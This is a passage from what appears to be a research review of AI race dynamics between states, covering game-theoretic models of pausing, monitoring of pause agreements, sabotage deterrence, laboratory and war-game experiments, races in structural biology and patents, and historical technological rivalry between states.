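
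| Effective hazard | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| 5% to 10% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above 10% a year | Only pacing |

The outcome in the middle row depends on the players' expectations. The limits rise in proportion to the growth at stake, so if α and β were ten times as large, pacing would require a hazard of at least 50 percent a year. Players who counted losses beyond their own lost profits would pace at a lower hazard. Faster safety research and greater patience also favour pacing.

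In the pacing equilibrium, a follower always races until it draws level, and a leader that chooses to pace lets it do so. An American government that considered parity with China a defeat would not accept this, but the model does not capture that objection because it gives a lead only commercial value. Pacing also becomes unattractive if safety is already far behind. With the figures above, a constant hazard of 7 percent and an interest rate of 15 percent, level players should stop and wait only if they are less than about ten months of full-speed progress beyond the threshold, and the wait is then at most 20 months. If they are further beyond it, both prefer to keep racing, so an agreement that would have worked early can fail if it comes late.

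Hidden capabilities make pacing harder because they delay the response to cheating. In the example, if a player sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, a year after developing it, a rival that cheats gains half a year's worth of full-speed progress and keeps that lead even after the other player starts racing too. At a constant hazard of 5.5 percent, pacing holds only if the delay is about a year or less. At 7 percent it holds with a delay of up to 4.7 years, and above 10 percent it holds with any delay. Outside evaluators who report on undeployed models would shorten the delay.

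### An agreement with a time limit

The safety threshold in that model rises on its own, and cheating is no easier in the fifth year than in the first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause during which both countries keep installing chips. It uses the scenario from Gan's model of competing labs and adds a follower that starts six months behind.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion of the leader's know-how, and diffusion is faster when the gap is wider. If the leader stops with a six-month lead, and 80 percent of the follower's progress at that point comes from diffusion, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. It would take six months at constant speed, but diffusion slows as the gap narrows because there is less left to learn. After six months the follower is still almost two months behind and moving at less than half its original speed,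 and its own research closes most of the remaining gap.

Gan takes the 12 months, like the six-month lag, from a proposal by the AI Futures Project rather than from data, and infers from the two figures that diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. How much China's developers depend on American models is an empirical question. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months, and one with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

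If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 percent. A joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27 percent, but an agreement can last longer, and a joint pause of 24 months lowers it to 7 percent. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the final level of capability, for instance because its AI can stop the other country's project. If the follower instead completes its own development, the risk is 94 percent with a 12-month pause by the leader and 79 percent with a 24-month joint pause.

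A state that slows down alone can make the world less safe. A domestic limit on monthly risk lowers the catastrophe risk from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent when there is no foreign rival. With a rival racing, the same limit raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, because the leader slows down late, when AI is most dangerous, and the follower catches up. To stay ahead, the leader needs to devote only about 0.86 percent of its computing power to capability research.

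Under an agreement to pause, each country is tempted to keep developing AI in secret. In Gan's model, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. If one cheats successfully, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating country before it overtakes the other, the other resumes development and the cheating country gets 1. Cheating then has a lower expected payoff than complying if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent, since 3.2 − 0.32 × (3.2 − 1) is about 2.5.

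The response window is the time inspectors have to catch a state that cheats. The gap in capability stays the same during the pause, but computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later advances faster. Inspectors then have less time to reach the same 32 percent chance of catching it, and have to work harder.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Gain to each from the agreement |
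|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost equals the gain after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time is 6.9 months. Beyond this limit, neither country would pay for enough monitoring. If the agreement also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors can verify this, complying becomes safer and the limit moves to 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to 31.8 months. By then only 4.2 months of the planned 36 remain, too few for a country that cheats to catch up before the pause ends. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

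The window shrinks whenever computing power keeps growing while capabilities stand still. A treaty that also froze the number of chips would prevent this. The dates are much less certain than the shrinking itself, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration. The payoffs assume catastrophe risks of 10 percent if both states comply and 40 percent if both race, far lower than the risks in the rest of the scenario. With the scenario's own risks, an agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that the leader would not resume development even if it caught the follower cheating, so threatening to resume would not deter the follower.

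With a 32 percent chance of detection, a determined cheat would also have a 68 percent chance of success. A government that wanted to catch 90 percent of cheats would need six times as much monitoring. By Gan's formula, that would cost 5.2 at the outset, more than three times the value of the agreement. The model therefore suits governments that care whether cheating is worthwhile on average, but few governments would rely on an average when their survival is at stake.

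### The threat of sabotage

Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, would need a five-year pause to hold, far longer than any of Gan's three limits. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips, and training would take place only in audited data centres.

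A threat to attack could deter cheating where a threat to resume development would not. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that the AI Futures Project and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, both outline how the two countries could sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. Rivalry would then slow development, because neither side could expect to benefit from a breakthrough. An attack would also slow deployment, because the chips used to develop AI also run it for customers.

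In the two-state example, let *C* be 1, so that without sabotage each state should race whatever the other does. Suppose a paused state can destroy a racing rival's data centres. The attack returns both states to a payoff of 0.5, unless it leads to a war as bad as a catastrophe. Letting the rival race is worth −0.15 to the paused state, so attacking is better if the chance of war is below 43 percent. A state that expects to be attacked if it races therefore pauses, because racing would give it at most 0.5, which it can get by pausing without risking war.

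*Against racing to AGI* supports part of this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that nothing can at present prevent a well-resourced state from sabotaging a data centre or hitting it with a missile, and that either attack could stop work there almost at once. The threat also becomes more credible as the paused state becomes more afraid of coming second. If *C* is 0, war is no worse than losing, and the paused state attacks however likely war is. Deterrence is therefore strongest when its failure is most likely to lead to war. Katzke and Futerman point out that an attacker might hope to keep a strike limited by using software or conventional weapons, and that this hope makes an attack more likely.

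The threat also requires each side to know how far the other has progressed. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. A state might attack an ordinary project because it looked decisive, or miss a decisive one. A covert cyberattack is also dangerous because its victim may enter a crisis without knowing that its systems no longer work.

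A follower that thinks it can win may prefer racing to attacking. Katzke and Futerman consider this one of only three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war. The other two are that its rivals do not realise what superintelligence would mean, or that the project stays secret. But a follower with a real chance of winning is close behind, which leaves the leader no time to spare for safety. The threat of sabotage would then be weakest when the race is closest, and each side would also have a reason to finish before the other decides to strike.

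## Laboratory experiments and war games

The race models predict that rivals try hardest when they are level, that a follower who is too far behind gives up, and that the leader can then relax. Economists have tested these predictions by paying people to play simplified races. In war games, which have looser rules, players act as governments and AI companies.

### More rivals

In *Appropriability and Market Structure in a Stochastic Invention Model*, Isaac and Reynolds (1988) had people invest in patent races that lasted a single period. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) summarise the result in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*. With more contestants, each one invested less, but total investment rose. Loury's model predicts this for firms that pay for research at the start.

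The same pair later ran experimental markets in which sellers also competed on price and output. In *Schumpeterian competition in experimental markets*, four sellers together did more research than a monopolist. Both experiments support the view that adding a developer makes the first success come sooner, even if each developer puts in less effort.

### Leaders, followers and ties

Kassab and Xie tested a version of Fudenberg and colleagues' patent race, in which a follower two steps behind should quit. Their 94 subjects played ten races each, with a randomly drawn opponent for each race. The first to collect 16 points won a prize worth 5 Canadian dollars. In every round, a player could buy nothing, one point for 5 cents or two points for 20 cents. If both players bought points, each got an extra one, which represents know-how leaking between rivals. Subjects earned about $29 on average,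 including $10 for attending.

In the long races, level players started with no points, and in the short ones they started with eight.

| Position | Predicted purchase per round | Average in long races | Average in short races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 points | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1 point, if ahead by two or more | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | Nothing, if behind by two or more | 0.84 | 0.96 |

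The order is as predicted, but followers kept buying nearly a point a round. Some of them were only one point behind, and the model predicts that those players will sometimes buy two points. Still, many followers clearly stayed in races they should have left under the model. They could see their opponent's score throughout, so misjudging the gap doesn't explain why they stayed. Staying in rarely helped, since players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time.

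Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty: A patent race experiment*, tested Harris and Vickers's model of a race with uncertain progress and found less support for the theory. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the size of the gap mostly did not affect investment as predicted. Tied players did invest more near the end of the race, but players in general also invested more as they made progress.

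Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races with many prizes and no fixed end, which are closer to Furman's picture of AI. In theory, small changes to the rules determine whether the rivals keep competing or one takes a permanent lead. The subjects in their experiment reacted much less to such changes than the theory predicts, and in most versions of the game one player gained an entrenched lead.

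The evidence that rivals try hardest when they are level is mixed, and the evidence that followers quit is weak. A real follower may keep going for longer than the models predict, even if it seldom wins, so it may be unsafe for a leader to slow down on the assumption that its rival has given up.

Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo, in which players could choose their research spending jointly or separately. Players who were level in the race were more likely to cooperate at the start than those who were not, but they stopped cooperating as the finish approached. If states behave similarly, an agreement to go slowly is easiest to reach between equal rivals early in the race, and becomes harder to keep as they near the end.

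### Tougher competition

Aghion and colleagues tested the prediction that tougher competition encourages innovation by firms that are level with their rivals and discourages it in firms that are behind. In their first experiment, 86 people in Zurich, mostly students, played in pairs and earned about $45 on average. In each round, one player could buy a chance of moving up a technological step. The price rose steeply, from 54 points for a 30 percent chance to 216 points for a 60 percent chance. Players who were behind got an extra 30 percentage points free, to represent copying.

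A player who was a step ahead received 200 points a round, and the follower received nothing. Players who were level received 100 points each under mild competition and nothing under fierce competition. The researchers also varied the expected length of the game by ending it after each round with a probability of either 10 or 80 percent. The table shows how fierce competition changed the chance of success that players bought in the first round.

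| Starting position | Chance that the game ends after each round | Effect of fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 10% | About 10 percentage points more (35%) |
| Level | 80% | About 6 points more (28%) |
| Behind | 10% | About 6 points less (20%) |
| Behind | 80% | About 11 points less (42%) |

All four effects are in the predicted direction. Followers reduced their effort less when the game was likely to last, probably because a follower who catches up can then take the lead. A state that expects to compete over AI for decades should be harder to discourage than one that expects a single decisive race.

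In a second experiment, 118 people played for 50 rounds under mild, intermediate and fierce competition. The leading player in each pair finished at an average level of 11.7, 12.2 and 13.5 respectively. As the theory predicts, pairs spent less time tied as competition became tougher, but total progress kept rising, so the falling half of the inverted U did not appear.

For states, the nearest equivalent of tougher competition in this sense is a stronger dislike of parity. This evidence suggests that a government that considers parity a defeat would try harder to escape it, like a player facing fierce competition.

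### Speed against safety

Unlike these races, the one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) included a risk. The researchers recruited 338 people online and told each one to act as a company racing another to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player who had gone further won 100 points.

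A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. People who accepted more risk in a separate test did not choose Unsafe more often than others.

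The prize structure may explain the first of these results. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds. If both players always choose Safe, each earns 59 points, 9 for the rounds and 50 for half the prize. If one player instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and runs only a ninth of the maximum risk. This is worth 103 points on average if the maximum is 60 percent and 99 if it is 90 percent, so the higher maximum barely reduces the incentive to choose Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe.

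The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found in the data was that people copied their rivals. Among level players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were a fifth to a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a rival who chose Safe, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again were higher with a larger lead. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations do not isolate the effect of one player's choice on the other's.

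A follower also has a less psychological reason to choose Unsafe. In the game, only players who win or tie can suffer a setback, so a player who is bound to lose can take shortcuts without risking one. In a real AI race, a reckless follower could still cause a disaster, before the race ended or by carrying on after it.

This experiment does not test the hazard externality, because players who took shortcuts put only themselves at risk. Players took shortcuts despite that risk. But some of the models with a shared danger give a state a reason to hold back when it expects its rival to do so. The copying in this experiment is mildly encouraging because it suggests that some people hold back when others do, contrary to the assumption that a rival will race whatever the other side does.

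### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop war game in which four teams play two states and two technology companies, usually from the United States and China. In each turn, the teams divide their research effort among AI technologies and choose up to two policy actions, which they can keep secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. Each team has its own victory conditions, and under some conditions all the teams lose. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version that tracked global instability with a measure called "world chaos".

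*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The table lists the patterns most relevant to racing and pausing.

| What happened | How common | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Companies raced each other | Generally | They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally |
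| Teams stole AI models or research secrets | Among the most common events | Throughout the games |
| Teams cooperated to slow down and work on safety | Difficult to achieve | Usually after a government nationalised a company or formed a partnership with it |
| Teams deceived each other under such agreements | Common | Trust was hard to establish |
| States used force before the final stage | Sometimes | Mostly over Taiwan, which could disrupt the supply of chips |
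| The losing bloc took military action | Often, when there was a race | To stop the winner from deploying the most advanced AI |

In the war games, disruption to the chip supply slowed AI but did not stop it. Rival teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between teams that had strong incentives to compete.

The facilitators came to believe that good outcomes often depend on an agreement that guarantees each state's autonomy, whatever its form of government. They also became more willing to accept that China might "win", especially when such an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the guarantee lowers the enmity between the two sides, because the side that comes second keeps control of its own country.

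These games are more useful for exploring how a race could unfold than for estimating how likely each outcome is. The findings come from the pooled recollections of three facilitators, who had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They also helped design the game, decided the results of the players' actions and wrote the paper. Because a facilitator decided how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be, the games cannot provide independent evidence that racing makes AI dangerous.

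The players were not typical either. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five took place at conferences of the Effective Altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is widespread. People with that background might cooperate more readily than a real cabinet would, so the most informative result is probably that they still found it so hard.

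### Language models as players

Researchers have also given such dilemmas to AI systems. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 1,535 scenarios, then tested 15 models on them. Each scenario has the structure of a standard game, such as the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt. In one scenario, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment while a rival makes the same choice.

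Overall, the models failed to choose the action best for both sides together in 39 percent of cases. The failure rate was 53 percent in prisoner's dilemmas and 43 percent in stag hunts. Changes to the rules improved the results by up to 31 percent, and adding a mediator worked best.

The models differed widely. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast only 2 percent. These results describe particular models and how their developers trained them, and are not evidence about how governments would behave.

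### From players to governments

Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause better than history can, because no government has ever faced the same race twice with only one rule changed. Aghion and colleagues changed how much players earned when they were tied and left the other rules alone, so the difference in effort must come from that change.

But the size of the effects does not carry over to governments. An experiment with a $5 prize cannot measure what a government would risk to avoid military defeat, and some people may stay in a losing race because they came to the laboratory to play. Government decisions also involve ministries, legislatures and companies with different interests. Intelligence Rising represents some of this, but each of its teams usually has only two or three people.

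Experience may also matter. In Kassab and Xie's experiment, followers bought an average of 1.04 points a round in their first five races and 0.76 in their last five, so they moved towards quitting as they learned. The early races are the better comparison because governments will not get to practise a race to advanced AI.

Time is the hardest part of these experiments to translate to the real world. A laboratory round takes about a minute and does not represent any particular length of time. When fierce competition leads a player who is level with a rival to buy a 10-percentage-point higher chance of success, this shows that competition can speed up research, but those 10 points cannot be converted into months of AI development.

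## Studies of past races between firms and between scientists

Real research projects have dates, so field studies can measure, in months, the effect of a rival. Races are hard to find, though, because a loser often abandons its project and leaves no public record. According to *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* (Thompson and Kuhn, 2017), an early study of disk-drive makers (Lerner, 1997) supports one of Reinganum's models of patent races. More detailed evidence on speed comes from biology.

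### Haste in protein research

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team grows a protein into crystals, fires X-rays at them and fits a model of the molecule to the resulting pattern. Journals require the team to deposit the model in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it secret until publication. If a second team deposits a model of the same or a very similar protein before the first team publishes, the two teams were racing, whether or not they knew it.

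A team that works for longer produces a better model of a protein but risks losing to a rival. Important proteins attract more rivals, so Hill and Stein expected scientists to rush the most important work and do it worst. To test this, they needed a measure of importance that did not depend on the quality of a team's work. They predicted each paper's citations from facts known before the project began, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction is rough, explaining about 18 percent of the variation in citation rank.

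They measured quality by the sharpness of the X-ray data, how well the model fits data the team had set aside, and how many of the protein's bonds have implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks all three, so authors cannot inflate them.

Hill and Stein's main sample contains 16,215 newly solved protein structures. They compared proteins near the top of the importance scale with those near the bottom. About 10 percent of the important proteins were the subject of a race, compared with 6 percent of the others. Projects typically took 1.8 years, and teams finished the important ones two and a half months sooner than the others. The resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, a drop that would move an average structure into roughly the bottom quarter.

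Difficulty seems to explain only part of the quality gap, though important proteins may be harder to solve. Controlling for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts quality, reduces the gap by only a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at the structural genomics consortia, publicly funded teams whose job is to map as many proteins as possible and who publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. If difficulty explained the whole gap, these teams should have had a similar one. Their structures of important proteins were also worse, but by much less, and they spent slightly longer on those proteins.

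| Comparison | Time | Quality | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important and unimportant proteins | 2.5 months less | 0.7 standard deviations lower | Important proteins may be harder |
| The same, among projects with the same lead scientist | 1.5 months less, not statistically significant | 0.5 lower | Important proteins may be harder |
| The same, after subtracting the pattern in the consortia | 4 months less | 0.4 lower | The consortia may differ in other ways |
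| Human proteins and others | 2 months less | 0.2 lower | Human proteins may differ in other ways |
| Proteins in a race and others | 5 months less | No clear difference | Misses rivals whom a team feared but who never appeared |

The last row fits poorly with the claim that racing lowers quality. Hill and Stein argue that whether a race occurred is a poor measure of the competition a team expected, and that this error hides the effect. But such an error should shrink the effects on time and quality by the same proportion. When they use human proteins as an indirect measure of competition, the estimated effect on time grows about 12-fold and the effect on quality almost 400-fold, so something else must be involved. Better teams may be more likely to end up in races, or human proteins may differ in ways that exaggerate the effect. The consortia provide stronger evidence, and the evidence that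 competition saves time is more consistent than the evidence that it lowers quality.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists how they would finish an imaginary project. Those told they almost certainly had a rival expected to take 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told they almost certainly had none. The first group's score for planned checks was only 3.4 percent lower. Among more than 8,000 scientists across structural biology and other fields, having a rival shortened the planned time in every field and reduced the planned checks in nearly all of them. Fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted replied, and people may not admit to skipping checks.

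### What the haste cost

A quick first version does little harm if others can easily improve on it. In structural biology, producing a better structure usually requires new crystals and a new experiment. Hill and Stein imagine a team that could produce a good structure in a year but rushes out a poor one in six months. Another team then needs a full year to produce the good one, so the two teams spend a total of 18 months on work that one could have done in a year.

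Later teams recover about three quarters of the lost quality, but the first improvement takes 3.1 years on average to appear, far longer than the few months that rushing saves. The delay matters for drug design, which needs precise structures. About 35 percent of the structures in the main sample fall short of a commonly proposed standard for the sharpness of the data.

Hill and Stein estimate that repeat work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The estimate is crude, partly because scientists would probably have repeated some of the work anyway as their equipment improved.

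Competition may also slow the spread of results. The consortia deposited a structure 0.6 years after collecting X-ray data, on average, compared with 1.7 years for other teams. The consortia worked on simpler proteins, but they also released most structures without waiting to write a paper. Competing scientists hurried more when a protein was important, yet they normally kept their results private until they had a manuscript ready.

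### What the loser keeps

Scientists rush because they expect to lose a lot by coming second. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the same archive to compare winners and losers in 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. In each race, the loser had deposited its structure before the winner's became public, so it would probably have been first without the winner.

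Losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations and were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. The loser still got 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations, whereas in many models of patent races the loser gets nothing. Scientists who lost received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work, and novices who lost received 34 percent fewer.

If better teams usually win, these figures exaggerate the effect of losing. This is less of a concern because Hill and Stein find that the order of finish is hard to predict from a team's experience or prestige. A bigger limitation is that the figures include only losers who had almost finished. A team beaten halfway through probably loses more, and the archive has no record of it if it quits before depositing anything.

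Reputation can affect citations more than finishing first does. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65 percent of their combined citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 percent.

Scientists also overestimate how likely they are to lose a race and how many citations they would lose as a result. Respondents to a survey of 822 authors put the chance of losing to a rival between submission and publication at 27 percent, compared with about 3 percent in the data. They expected a loser to receive 59 percent fewer citations than the winner, nearly three times the actual loss.

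Overestimating the loss from coming second could be enough to make a team rush. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of publishing in any month, and another month's work would make a paper 2 percent more valuable. If coming second lowers the paper's value by 21 percent, the risk of being beaten that month lowers its expected value by about 1 percent, so the team should keep working. If the team believes that coming second lowers the value by 59 percent, it expects a loss of about 3 percent from that risk, so it publishes at once.

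A computer simulation in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* finds a similar effect. Rewarding whoever is first leads simulated scientists to use smaller samples, and giving more credit to those who come second weakens this tendency. Bova and colleagues' pledge to share the winnings from AI relies on the same principle.

### What a patent winner gains

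Most patent races end less dramatically than the one between Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who filed patents for the telephone on the same day. Bell won and founded a successful company, and few people remember Gray, as Neil Thompson recounts in IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020).

The US patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so two firms can file for the same invention without knowing about each other. An examiner later rejects the second firm's overlapping claims. Thompson and Kuhn use these rejections to identify races, and find that 10 to 11 percent of patents were part of one. The loser usually still gets a patent on whatever the winner did not claim. In slides on the same study, Thompson and Kuhn (2019) therefore contrast the "winner takes all" of theory with "winner takes more" in practice.

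Thompson's study of patent races compares firms that filed at nearly the same time, to isolate the effect of winning. Winners did 14 percent more related research afterwards. Losers were almost three times as likely to abandon the invention, according to MIT Sloan, where Thompson worked. But winning a single race had no detectable effect on a firm's total research spending or profits. Large firms take part in many races and win about as many as they lose.

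Hong (2024), in *Beyond the finish line*, proposes that losing a patent race makes a firm innovate more than winning does, because of managers' own concerns. The firm might drop the project it lost and put more effort into others. A state that fell behind in one kind of AI might likewise concentrate on another kind or on wider use.

### From laboratories to states

Many races continue until both sides file for a patent or deposit their results, which is evidence against the patent models in which a slight lead ends the contest. These races do not show how common the discouragement effect is, because a firm or team that quits early appears in neither set of records. The studies also do not test the inverted U, because they compare projects that are more or less likely to have a rival and do not measure how intensely rivals compete.

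The protein data cover the time from when a team has its X-ray data to when it deposits the structure. The team spends much of that time refining and checking its model of the protein, which is more like testing a trained AI system before release than like developing one. The data are therefore better evidence that rivalry leads to earlier releases than that it leads to earlier discoveries.

States may lose more than scientists by coming second, and the size of that loss can change the type of game they are playing. In Abraham and colleagues' example, winning is worth 100 and second place is worth 40. Raising second place to 79, as the citation figures would imply, cuts the gain from accelerating alone from 12 to 4.2. An added danger that lowers each country's payoff by 5 would then outweigh that gain and turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If both governments believed what the surveyed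 scientists believe, second place would be worth 41 and the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma.

Better information could therefore slow a race between states that overestimate what they would lose or how close their rival is. If the rival really were close, better information would not help, because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model are less careful when they know this.

Structural biologists once had an informal rule that when a team announced it had grown crystals of a protein, others would usually leave that protein alone. The rule let teams compete to grow the crystals, which was the most uncertain stage, and removed the pressure to rush afterwards. It broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Two governments with a similar rule would each have only one rival to watch, but each might gain far more than a team of scientists by breaking it.

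Rushing also has different consequences in structural biology and in AI. Redoing a protein structure costs about $120,000, and usually someone other than the team that rushed pays for it, which is a small-scale version of the hazard externality. Nobody could redo the work after an AI catastrophe, and the state that caused it would suffer too. A state therefore has a stronger reason to be careful than a biologist does, so the drop in the quality of protein structures cannot be used to estimate how much safety a state would give up.

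## Studies of past technological rivalry between states

Unlike firms and scientists, states compete over technology partly because they fear attack. Political scientists have tested whether this fear makes countries adopt new technology faster. The nuclear and space races also show what happens when a rival drops out or proves much weaker than expected.

### The balance of power and the spread of technology

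Many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some decades, while in others adoption is slow everywhere. Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, offer a political explanation. New technology threatens established businesses, which press governments to block it. A government resists this pressure more if it may soon face a dispute with another state. In their model, a country that is much weaker than its adversary backs down, so better technology matters most between near equals. When power is more evenly spread, disputes between near equals are more common, and governments do more to help new technology.

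Milner and Solstad tested whether technology spreads faster when power is less concentrated among states. They tracked 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured the concentration of power from each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel output. When concentration is one standard deviation below its average, the use of a technology per person grows by 5.6 percent a year instead of 4.26 percent, so it doubles in roughly 12 years instead of 16. Changes in concentration help to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. The effect is about a fifth larger when the analysis excludes televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict.

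Every country faces the same concentration of power in a given year, so the study's more than 80,000 observations contain only 188 yearly values of concentration, and neighbouring years are much alike. The result is therefore less certain than it would be with 80,000 independent observations. When Milner and Solstad average all countries together and control for one other worldwide trend, the spread of democracy, the estimated effect shrinks by about a third. A trend they left out could account for more of it. They also found no link between concentration and the dates of the inventions, so their evidence is about the diffusion of technology, not its development.

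The result is hard to apply to a rivalry between two large states, because the index of concentration depends on the squares of states' shares. Suppose the United States has 30 percent of the world's capabilities and China has 10 percent. Their squared shares sum to 0.10. If China takes 10 percentage points from the United States, the sum falls to 0.08 and adoption should speed up, but if China takes them from many small states, the sum rises to 0.13 and adoption should slow down.

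Sweden's railways illustrate the proposed mechanism. For more than 25 years, the Swedish parliament refused to pay for railways, and private attempts to build them failed. Landowners feared the political effects of industry, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Parliament approved large public investments soon after the Crimean War broke out in 1853. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Swedes had known for years that trains could move troops, but they now felt more threatened. By the early 1870s, the government was spending almost 15 percent of its revenue on building railways.

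### Threats and invention

In *The Politics of Innovation*, the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor makes a similar claim about invention. His theory of "creative insecurity" holds that countries innovate most when threats from abroad outweigh tensions at home, because a government will then override the people who lose from new technology. Innovation helps a threatened country make its own weapons or earn the foreign currency to buy them. Taylor's *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?* (2018) lists Finland, Israel, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan as the rapid innovators of recent decades.

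Taylor supports this claim with modest correlations between military disputes and innovation from 1975 to 1995. None exceeds about 0.35, so disputes account for at most about an eighth of the differences in innovation between countries. He also judges the balance of threats partly by strikes, inequality, and imports of food and energy, any of which might affect innovation directly.

*Innovation and Threats* (2020) uses a different measure, the combined power of the states whose foreign policies differ most from a country's own. It also finds that threatened countries innovate more, particularly in defence technology. Its author acknowledges that governments respond to the threats they perceive, which a measure of power can miss. The article cites Schmid and Huang, who argue that different views of what railways meant for national security led Japan to adopt them and China not to. Many Chinese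 officials feared that railways would help foreign armies to invade. Fear of a rival can therefore slow adoption if a government believes the technology would help the rival more.

### First place and wide use

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding argues that being first matters less than most accounts of great-power rivalry assume. He studies three industrial revolutions and concentrates on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which are useful in almost every industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standard parts through American factories, and to the many mechanical engineers who could work with them. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the United States, where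 computers spread more widely through the rest of the economy.

If AI follows this pattern, a country that reaches a capability a year late could still gain more from it than its rival by training more people to use it. A pause in development would then set a country back less than the race models predict, provided that it kept deploying the systems it already had. But Ding studies only three cases, each unfolding over decades. A lead that reinforces itself, as in many of Sytsma's simulations, could grow before ordinary diffusion had much effect. Ding also offers little evidence about weapons, which can be decisive long before a technology spreads through the economy.

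The space race shows that a contest for first place may bring little wider growth. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) estimate how NASA's contracts affected American manufacturing. NASA might have favoured places that would have grown anyway, so they had to separate the effect of its spending from that growth. They used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list the skills that a space programme required. They then used patents from before 1958 to identify the industries and counties that already had those skills, and compared their later growth with that of others.

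Manufacturing output, employment and investment grew faster in the places with space skills. But in their 2023 draft, Kantor and Whalley estimate that each dollar of contracts added about $1.60 to manufacturing output, similar to the effect of other government spending. They found no sign that nearby firms became more productive. The estimates exclude gains abroad, gains outside manufacturing, and the results of research at universities and NASA's own centres. Kantor and Whalley called the overall effects "meaningful" in the draft but "only modest" in the published article. Kantor told Florida State University (2026) that the geopolitical benefits were real and were what the government was paying for.

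### When the rival stops

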